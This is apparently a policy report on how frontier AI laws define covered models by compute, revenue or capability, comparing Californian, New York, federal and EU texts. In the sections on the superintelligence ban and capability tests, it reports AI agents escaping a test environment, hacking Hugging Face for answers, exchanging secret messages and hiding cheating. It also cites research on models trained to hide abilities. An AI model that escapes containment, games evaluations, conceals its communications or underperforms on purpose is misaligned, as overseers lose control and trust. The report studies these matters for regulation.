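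The fixed $100 million threshold could also have excluded dangerous models. The bill required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the agency could not change the $100 million. If models trained with 10²⁶ operations became both cheap and dangerous, only the legislature could bring them back under the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) acknowledged this risk.

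### Fine-tuned models under SB 1047

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. The sponsors had to decide when a company that fine-tunes a model takes over responsibility from the original developer. An early version, quoted in the blog post *SB 1047 is weakened*, set the threshold at 25% of the original training compute. Under the final text, a company instead became the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

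Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the $10 million floor was permanent and that no agency could lower it. He added that a company had to spend the whole amount itself, so fine-tuning that others had already done on an open model would not count against someone who downloaded it. At 2024 prices, the compute threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $30 million to reach, so the $10 million floor had no immediate effect. It would have protected small companies if the agency had later lowered the compute threshold.

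The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more concerned that the original developer stayed responsible for what others made of its model with less compute than the threshold. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 had learned from 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many, according to a leak that the committee considered roughly accurate. A developer would have had to guard against every change that anyone could make with up to almost a third of the original compute, and the committee doubted that this was possible.

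The final text may have solved this problem by accident. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters had probably copied the cost condition from the definition of a covered model. The original developer could still have been liable if its own model had materially enabled the harm.

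### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more dangerous. He also objected that the law would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted a law that considered whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

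Newsom's alternative was to regulate AI by how it is used. This suits decisions about jobs and loans but works poorly for mass-casualty attacks. Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, had argued at Wiener's town hall that using a model to build a weapon is already illegal, but the law will not stop a terrorist group. Newsom's objection about small models was stronger, because SB 1047 placed no duty on a cheap model, however dangerous it was.

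### SB 53 and the two tiers

Newsom commissioned the California expert report that advised lawmakers to make thresholds easy to change, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in late September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its scope still depends on size and money, the measures he had criticised a year earlier. The duties changed far more than the scope did, since SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report.

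The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) explains the two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

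Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that covers, for example, the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The developer must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Staff who raise safety concerns have legal protection. Only a large developer must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must summarise its risk assessments for each model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

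The bill became narrower on the way, and the committee was open about the reason, which was to meet opponents' concerns.

- The revenue line rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Developers below the line got the lighter duties.
- Foundation models below the compute threshold dropped out.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

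These changes exempted developers whose coverage was disputed. A developer with revenue of $300 million can afford to write a safety framework, so the higher threshold is hard to defend as protection for start-ups.

Opponents also won a change in how the law is updated. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final version gives the California Department of Technology an advisory role instead. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics, industry and open-source developers, and it may propose criteria based on what models can do. The Texas drone law never had a yearly review like this. The definitions change only if the legislature passes an amendment, and legislators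 can ignore the department's advice. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figure itself.

The revenue test also works with a delay. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would remain in the lower tier until the end of 2027, even though its models spread fastest that year.

### New York's change of test

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The act bound only a "large developer", which had to have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

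The spending condition had almost no effect on ordinary frontier models, since anyone who had trained one had already spent more than $100 million. It mattered for distillation. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have made a frontier model, but the act would not have applied because the start-up would not have been a large developer. If a company had already trained a $150 million model, the act would have covered its distilled models too.

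Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article and adopted California's tests of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It dropped the cost condition, the distillation clause and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

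Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out the differences New York kept from California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file details of their ownership and pay towards the cost of the office that supervises them. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and a public research consortium called Empire AI, while California exempts no universities. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, but it can only recommend updates to the law itself, in a yearly report from 2028. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

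The change made compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it removed the distillation clause, the only part of any of these laws that dealt directly with a cheap copy of an expensive model.

### Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois followed with its own frontier law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

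In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal version in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It starts from the same 10²⁶ operations but has three tiers. It measures money over the previous 36 months, counts affiliates, and repeats the measurement every month.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Added duties |
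|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each model, incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing checks by a licensed private verifier |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the higher tiers as based on AI spending. This suits the purpose better than California's test, because a company can spend billions on training before it has much to sell. The 36-month window also makes it harder to drop out of a tier after one poor year.

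Under the federal bill, a new official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the official to aim the thresholds at developers who present catastrophic risk, taking "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute figure, so the official would have to ignore them or ask Congress for an amendment. Any increase would take effect after at least 180 days.

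Trahan has since revised the bill, which is not law. The July text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. According to a December 2026 article in Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. If so, a company could face both the federal and state tiers.

### Four developers under five texts

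The developers in this example are invented.

- **University:** a private university with a teaching hospital and $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for $60 million, as academic research.
- **Start-up:** a small company spends $1 million fine-tuning an open model that someone else trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.
- **Laboratory:** a well-funded company has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years. One of its models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $200 million. It earns $20 million a year.
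- **Large company:** it earns $20 billion a year, has spent $15 billion on AI in three years and trains a model with 10²⁷ operations for $500 million.

| Developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, 2025 text | RAISE, amended | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Outside | Full duties | Outside | Exempt if in New York | Lowest tier |
| Start-up | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Unclear |
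| Laboratory | Covered | Light duties | Covered | Light duties | Large |
| Large company | Covered | Full duties | Covered | Full duties | Very large |

SB 53's revenue test counts all gross revenue, including tuition and hospital bills, so a rich private university that passed the compute threshold would be in the upper tier. The laboratory, which is much closer to the risk the law addresses, would be in the lower one. No university is known to have trained a model that large, so this over-inclusion remains theoretical. An exemption like New York's would remove it.

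All three current texts count the original training run and later fine-tuning together, so the start-up's finished model exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Cooley therefore advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law applies to them. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the start-up itself used only a tiny fraction of it. The federal text omits those words, so one could read it as covering the start-up, and restoring them would remove the ambiguity.

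The same words leave a gap in the state laws. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total, so it is a frontier model, but neither company used enough computing power to be a frontier developer.

A test based on the model's cost covers the laboratory, but it has light duties under a revenue test. The federal bill puts it in the middle tier only because it earned $60 million in three years, above the $50 million threshold. If it sold nothing while working towards a more powerful model, it would drop to the lowest tier despite having spent $1.5 billion.

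### Whether to regulate the company or the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based rules in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They proposed that frontier AI regulation apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of being triggered by the properties of a single model.

A threshold on a developer's finances can help a law address risks that do not come from a single released model. For example, a developer may use a dangerous system internally for months or fail to protect its models from theft. Rules for the company can cover its security and its internal use of models, including those it built by distillation or by extra training on a small base model. A developer's finances are also easier to verify than training compute, and a high spending threshold exempts start-ups even after the price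 of 10²⁶ operations has fallen to a few million dollars.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies more strongly here, because a small firm can make a dangerous model by distilling a leading one, or by training an open one on dangerous biology for a tiny fraction of the original cost. Although a company's revenue is a reasonable proxy for its ability to pay for compliance, it is a poor proxy for the harm its model could do.

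Supporters of these thresholds can reply that the largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so rules for them give everyone else some warning. Many small firms also build on the large developers' models, so duties on those developers affect the models that small firms start with. These arguments are fairly strong for a law that requires disclosure, but weaker once the knowledge and the model files are public, because the original company's safety framework cannot recall them.

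The American texts adopt only part of the Carnegie proposal. Each keeps the compute threshold as an entry condition and uses a financial test to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Used this way, the financial test can only reduce coverage. It exempts harmless developers but also some harmful ones, and it cannot cover a rich company's dangerous model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the compute threshold. A rule that applied the duties when either test was met would cover that model, but it would also cover many of the company's harmless models.

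The tiers make this choice less stark, because a developer below the revenue threshold still has to report incidents. SB 53 encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations but does not require it. California could make these reports mandatory. Because a report would be owed only after something had gone badly wrong, the requirement would burden almost no harmless start-ups, and the state would learn when a small model had become dangerous.

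## Rules based on what a model can do

A capability-based rule applies to a model because of what it can do, usually as shown by tests. A developer's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply with a law, but not whether its model can help someone make a virus. In principle, a capability-based rule would cover a cheap distilled model that can design a pathogen and leave out an enormous one that only forecasts the weather. It would not need revising when chips got cheaper. The difficulty is deciding whether a model has the ability. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a very broad rule of this kind, a ban on superintelligent AI and on any system with a trait that might lead to it.

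### Turning an ability into a legal test

Legislators first have to name the ability they want to regulate, and most dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the company that must fix them and the thief who wants to exploit them. The export control on intrusion software caused the same problem for antivirus makers. Naming a harmful purpose in the rule doesn't solve this, because the user chooses the purpose.

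A rule based on what a model can do requires someone to test for the ability, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model breaks into a practice server in 5% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, but one who allows 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A real attacker can also keep trying, since he can see whether he got in.

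A model may also have abilities that it doesn't show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. Training the models on a few good demonstrations often brought the hidden ability back. Testers who only ask a model questions can therefore miss a dangerous ability that a determined user could bring out with further training.

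The pass mark is also a proxy. Suppose a rule covers any model that completes at least half the tasks in a test. If the test has 20 tasks, a model that would succeed 45% of the time in the long run has a 41% chance of being covered, and one that would succeed 55% of the time has a 25% chance of not being covered. With 200 tasks, these chances drop to about 9% and 7%. A longer test reduces both errors, while moving the pass mark reduces one and increases the other. But experts need a long time to write hundreds of realistic tasks on a subject such as weapons.

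Tests also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair real software. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the test (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A statute that named such a benchmark would soon need amending, but one that named none would invite the complaint that California's Chamber of Commerce made about the performance clause in SB 1047, that developers could not tell what it meant.

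Finally, legislators must decide who tests and when. The developer knows its model best but has a stake in the result. Testing cannot start until the model exists, and by then the developer may already be using it internally. A rule that applies only at release does not cover that use, but if the rule also covers development, a company can break it before knowing what its model can do.

### The ban on superintelligence

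Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and published the text on 23 September. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter from the department.

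A system meets the definition of superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, or if it meets a comparison with human performance. The comparison changed during September. The first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Stan describes the introduced text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes a system that exceeds human ability.

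The change matters for models on sale. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president said it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals people at most intellectual work. If Astra does qualify, the first summary would have covered it.

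The later wording is harder to apply to Astra's successors. In November the computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas for a fast algorithm that researchers had sought for decades, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Few people could have found the algorithm, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of 18 November estimated that in October its agents completed without help only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

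Whether a model exceeds human performance in most tasks also depends on which humans it is compared with. A model that beats the average person at 80 of 100 kinds of task but beats the best specialist at only 30 would meet the test only if the comparison is with the average person.

The first summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. This phrase has a sound purpose, since a developer could otherwise hold back one component and stay legal. But modification is often inexpensive. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the additions it studied, such as tools and better prompting, raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If "easily"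 means cheaply, a legal model could become illegal when someone else publishes a better way to modify it. Neither Stan nor Cappelletti mentions the phrase when describing the definition as introduced.

### Precursor traits and the models on sale

The bill's ban on precursors matters more for present models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, including for internal use. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names more of the six.

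The table sets five of the six beside reports about recent AI systems. The reports about hacking and viruses come from the sponsors, in Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The one about deception comes from Axios, and the one about software from Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

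| Trait | Evidence that present AI has it | Harmless system that might also fit |
|---|---|---|
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of short research tasks unaided | A program that tunes the settings of other models |
| Get around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had hacked other companies | A tool that a bank uses to attack its own network |
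| Help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Someone has used AI to create new viruses | A model that designs viruses to kill resistant bacteria |
| Deceive humans | OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating | A poker program that bluffs |
| Modify its own functions | Leading models write and refine their own software | A coding assistant that edits its own settings |

In 2019 Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University built Pluribus, a poker program that used bluffing to beat professionals. Its main training would have cost about $150 in rented computing. Reason mentions no minimum size for the precursor ban, whereas the pause starts at 10²⁵ operations. A defence lawyer would argue that bluffing at cards could never lead to superintelligence. That argument fails if the ban covers any program with a listed trait, whether or not the trait "could lead to" superintelligence.

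Reason focuses on the research trait. It cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research. People could debate whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason argues that "automate" has no such qualifier. That argument is a little hasty, because automating "the process" of research could mean automating all of it, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. But an AI that doubles the pace of improvement would probably count as greatly accelerating research, so Reason is probably right that the bill would outlaw leading models.

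The best evidence for that conclusion comes from the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. They looked at the models on sale and decided that they were too dangerous. The ban on current leading models is therefore contested but deliberate, unlike San Francisco's accidental ban on iPhones.

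### The case for drawing the line early

The sponsors rely mainly on an incident in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Sanders's office adds that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

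Some people in the industry also support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer.

These incidents give the sponsors a reasonable answer to the charge that the ban covers too much. A ban that started only when a system could overpower its makers would start too late to enforce, so the law has to act on earlier signs. If the sponsors are right about the danger, needlessly banning even a large number of models would be a small harm by comparison. But the argument depends on the listed traits being good predictors of that danger, and some predict it much better than others. An AI that does most of an AI laboratory's research could plausibly lead to superintelligence, while much simpler programs already deceive people.

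The argument also does little to justify the penalties. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Reason* points out that criminal liability covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, and a company could hardly deny knowing about the risk after the bill's sponsors had described its products. Because the ban includes possession, someone who downloaded an open model to run at home might also be at risk of prosecution.

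The ban on possession also creates a problem for testing. A developer that tests its model thoroughly and finds a precursor trait has produced evidence against itself, and could have claimed ignorance more convincingly if it had tested carelessly. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests a way for a company to come forward. Unless the law also protected companies that came forward promptly, the penalties would discourage the testing on which the ban depends.

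Others who want tougher regulation thought the proposal too broad. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a pause might be necessary, even one lasting years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. According to Roll Call, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban.

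Congress already had a narrower definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill defined superintelligence by several conditions that a system must meet together, none of which Pluribus meets: operating by itself for long periods, matching or exceeding people at most tasks, and having the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control.

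The consequences were milder too. Developers would have had to take part in a federal testing programme, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine for violations at at least $1 million a day. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress judge whether systems might reach superintelligence and would develop options for oversight, including nationalisation. Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on systems with any one trait, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal proposed testing for systems with a group of traits. The two approaches could be combined so that a system with one trait would be tested and a system with several would be banned.

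In November, according to Reason, Casar wanted a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. That bill would no longer cover AI that plays poker or designs vaccines. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions once without defining. A ban on AI "that improves AI" would cover routine tools that every laboratory uses, so the drafters would have to choose how much of the work the AI must do without people before the ban applies.

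### Designating a model in the European Union

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk without relying on the compute presumption, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy
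- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion directly concerns tested ability. Three measure the size of the model or its training, and two measure how many people use it. The number of users is sensible to consider because a fault in a popular model affects more people, but it can make a popular model with modest abilities look more dangerous than an obscure one that is good at biology. The Commission may weigh the criteria as it likes, so the annex is a standard for officials to apply and not a test that a developer can run on its own model.

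This makes the power less predictable than the compute threshold but reduces the damage from a poor criterion. Designation affects one named model at a time and does not ban it. After six months, a provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. The investigations Reuters reported on 4 December 2026 concern Anthropic and OpenAI, whose largest models exceed the compute threshold and so need no designation. The power matters more for capable models below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's R1.

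Comparing a model with its strongest rivals is a poor test for a law about danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear. A fixed list of dangerous abilities, like the one Sanders and Casar wrote, avoids this problem.

### Approval, evaluators and liability

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes two American proposals that would have the government examine models without banning them for having a particular trait. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither was law as of 4 December 2026.

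Requiring approval before release keeps untested models off the market, but harmless models have to wait along with dangerous ones, so the burden depends on how quickly officials work. The requirement also doesn't cover a company's internal use of a model. Evaluators who work inside the company can test unfinished models and repeat the tests as the models improve. This makes it harder for the company to present a weakened version for an examination, but the evaluators may come to depend on the company for information, as bank examiners sometimes do.

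The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability avoids most of the problems of a capability test, because a court looks at what a model did and nobody has to specify its abilities in advance. It suits an incident like the hacking of Hugging Face, where a victim can sue. It offers much less protection against a catastrophe whose damages a company could never pay.

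Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Tests written when the law passed would probably be out of date by then, because the share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled from 23% to 46% in the seven months to October 2026. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so officials would need a scale for measuring that growth.

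### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring this with perplexity, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

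A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities p that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

Perplexity = e^loss, where loss is the average of −ln p

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those tokens, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

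Perplexity has advantages over training compute. It reflects better algorithms and data, which a count of operations does not, and it would reveal a small distilled model that predicts as well as a large one. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A regulator who tracked only compute could have missed this acceleration.

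The figures are hard to turn into a legal limit, however. The scaling law used earlier for compute thresholds gives a perplexity of about 6.3 for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and 5.9 for one trained with 10²⁷. A hundredfold increase in compute lowers perplexity by only 7%, and switching from news articles to poetry could easily change it more, so every model would have to be tested on the same secret text. OpenAI's published record is for its own code, which outsiders cannot use for comparison. Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison would have to be per character.

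A limit relative to human ability also requires a measurement of that ability. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. That is a perplexity of 1.5 to 2.5 per letter, a wide range for a legal baseline.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without improving its predictions of text, so a developer at the limit could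 keep adding abilities without exceeding it.

A perplexity limit would also be easy to game. A developer could mix the model's predictions equally with random guessing among 100,000 tokens. Each likely token would then get about half its former probability, so perplexity would roughly double. But the tokens' ranking would stay the same, so a model that always picks the likeliest one would write the same answers as before. An inspector with access to the model's internal workings could detect this trick, though not every subtler one. Under a limit, developers gain by making their models look weak, whereas the usual worry is that they inflate benchmark scores.

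Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it to choose which models to test further. Even for that purpose, perplexity would need to be combined with another measure. A model trained only on gene sequences predicts English very badly, so no limit based on ordinary text would cover it, although it might be better at designing a virus than any chatbot.
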